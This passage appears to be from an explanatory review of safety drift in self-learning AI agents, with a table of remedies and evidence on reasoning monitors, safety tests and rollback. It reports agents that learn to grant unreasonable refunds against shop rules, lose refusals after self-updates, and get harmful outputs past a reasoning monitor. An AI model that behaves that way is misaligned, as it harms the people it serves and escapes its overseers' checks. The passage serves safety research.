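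Liu and colleagues point out that many Moltbook posts discussed safety, including 34 of the 100 most popular. Reading repeated warnings about attacks may make an agent more careful, just as reading only about successful refunds may make it less careful.

### Would a separate reviewer cause the same drift?

Most of these agents didn't learn from a reviewer that read their trajectories and explained their mistakes. The coding agent learned from its own attempts, and the 40-case experiments used ready-made memories. The 100-round service experiment came closer because another model wrote comments, but that model played a customer and wasn't responsible for protecting the shop. In SEABench, a judge commented on whether the agent had completed the task, and the agent decided what to store.

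The first two kinds of drift should still occur with a separate reviewer. Full rewrites can lose details no matter who wrote the original lesson. Ray and Goyal also found in their audit that models write overly broad rules when they work from complete trajectories.

The effect on safety is harder to predict. A reviewer that knew the shop's rules could have objected to the unreasonable refund before the agent learned from its high rating, but one that commented only on customer satisfaction would have reinforced the mistake. A reviewer's lesson might also affect the agent more strongly than a stored example because it is phrased as an instruction. None of these studies compares lessons from a competent reviewer with the agent's own memories, so the size of the risk is unknown.

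SEABench suggests one precaution, having the reviewer comment on safety as well as completion. The benchmark deliberately withheld safety feedback, so it can't show how much this would help.

### Which remedies have evidence?

| Remedy | Evidence | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Small, separate edits | Higher accuracy than full rewrites | Unknown, because the test didn't measure safety |
| Telling the agent that memories are only for reference | Fewer unsafe responses | 13.1% of attacks on the coding agent succeeded |
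| Monitoring the agent's reasoning | Stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs | 23 outputs got through |
| Removing old or little-used notes | No loss of accuracy on one task | Unknown, because the test didn't measure safety |
| Recording each rule's origin | Recommended without a test | Unknown |
| Safety tests after every update | Recommended without a test | Unknown |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Recommended without a safety test | Unknown |

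Editing one item at a time prevents a bad rewrite from destroying the other items. It also seems to limit the effect of bad advice. Zhang and colleagues had the reviewer give harmful advice while ACE learned a financial labelling task. Accuracy was 70.7 per cent without ACE and 78.3 per cent with normal feedback. It was 76.1 per cent when every fifth update was harmful and 66.7 per cent when every update was harmful.

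These figures measure accuracy, not whether separate edits also preserve refusals. Separate edits also wouldn't have prevented the invented refund mistake, because each of the three instructions was already a separate item.

Instructions to the agent reduced the drift on average but did not eliminate it. When Shao and colleagues told agents to use their memories only for reference and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. In the 40-case experiment, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Safety instructions also helped on average in Liu's experiment, but two models became less safe in sales and most of the harm in customer service remained.

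Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's private reasoning and looks for risks that remain in its plan. In a test with Kimi K2.5, it stopped about 71 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped only 54.8 per cent when the danger lay in a tool, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool exposes private data. The monitor also needs access to the full reasoning, which some providers don't give.

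ACE can remove older or less useful notes when the playbook reaches a set length. On the financial labelling task, accuracy was 78.6 per cent with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3 per cent with a limit of 100,000. A smaller playbook is easier to check, but pruning won't necessarily remove the dangerous notes. The refund agent might use its rule about complaints every day, while the rule for a rare product recall goes unused for years. It is safer to have someone review a note when it expires, before the system deletes it.

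To show where each instruction came from, the system could store its date, the trajectory, the reviewer's comment and any earlier instructions it relied on. The shop's manager could then see that the rule about all complaints came from one jammed zip. Shao and colleagues recommend a log of self-modifications that nobody can alter. The log would have to cover more than the agent's notes, since Liu and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook also stored what they had learned in code, log files and descriptions of their skills.

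**Repeated safety tests.** Held-out tasks and separate roles can catch some bad updates, but safety tests have to include behaviour that the feedback never mentions. The number of tests matters too. Suppose an update makes the agent unsafe on 5 per cent of the relevant requests. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss the problem is

$$0.95^n$$

Shao's service experiment used ten tests, which can reveal a sudden collapse but will often miss a small change. The chance of missing a small change is about 60 per cent with ten tests and 5 per cent with 60.

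The developer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original agent. If every update lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point, each drop may look like chance, but the rate will have fallen 20 points after 20 updates.

If a test reveals a problem, the developer can roll back to the last version that passed. Wahi's prompt-rewriting system reversed changes that lowered its pass rate on tasks, but none of these studies measures how much safety a rollback recovers. Restoring an old text should bring back the old behaviour if nothing else has changed, but it also discards every good lesson the agent has learned since. To keep those lessons, the developer would need to know which instructions to remove.

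When an agent's weights have drifted, returning to an earlier copy may work better than repairing the current model. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.
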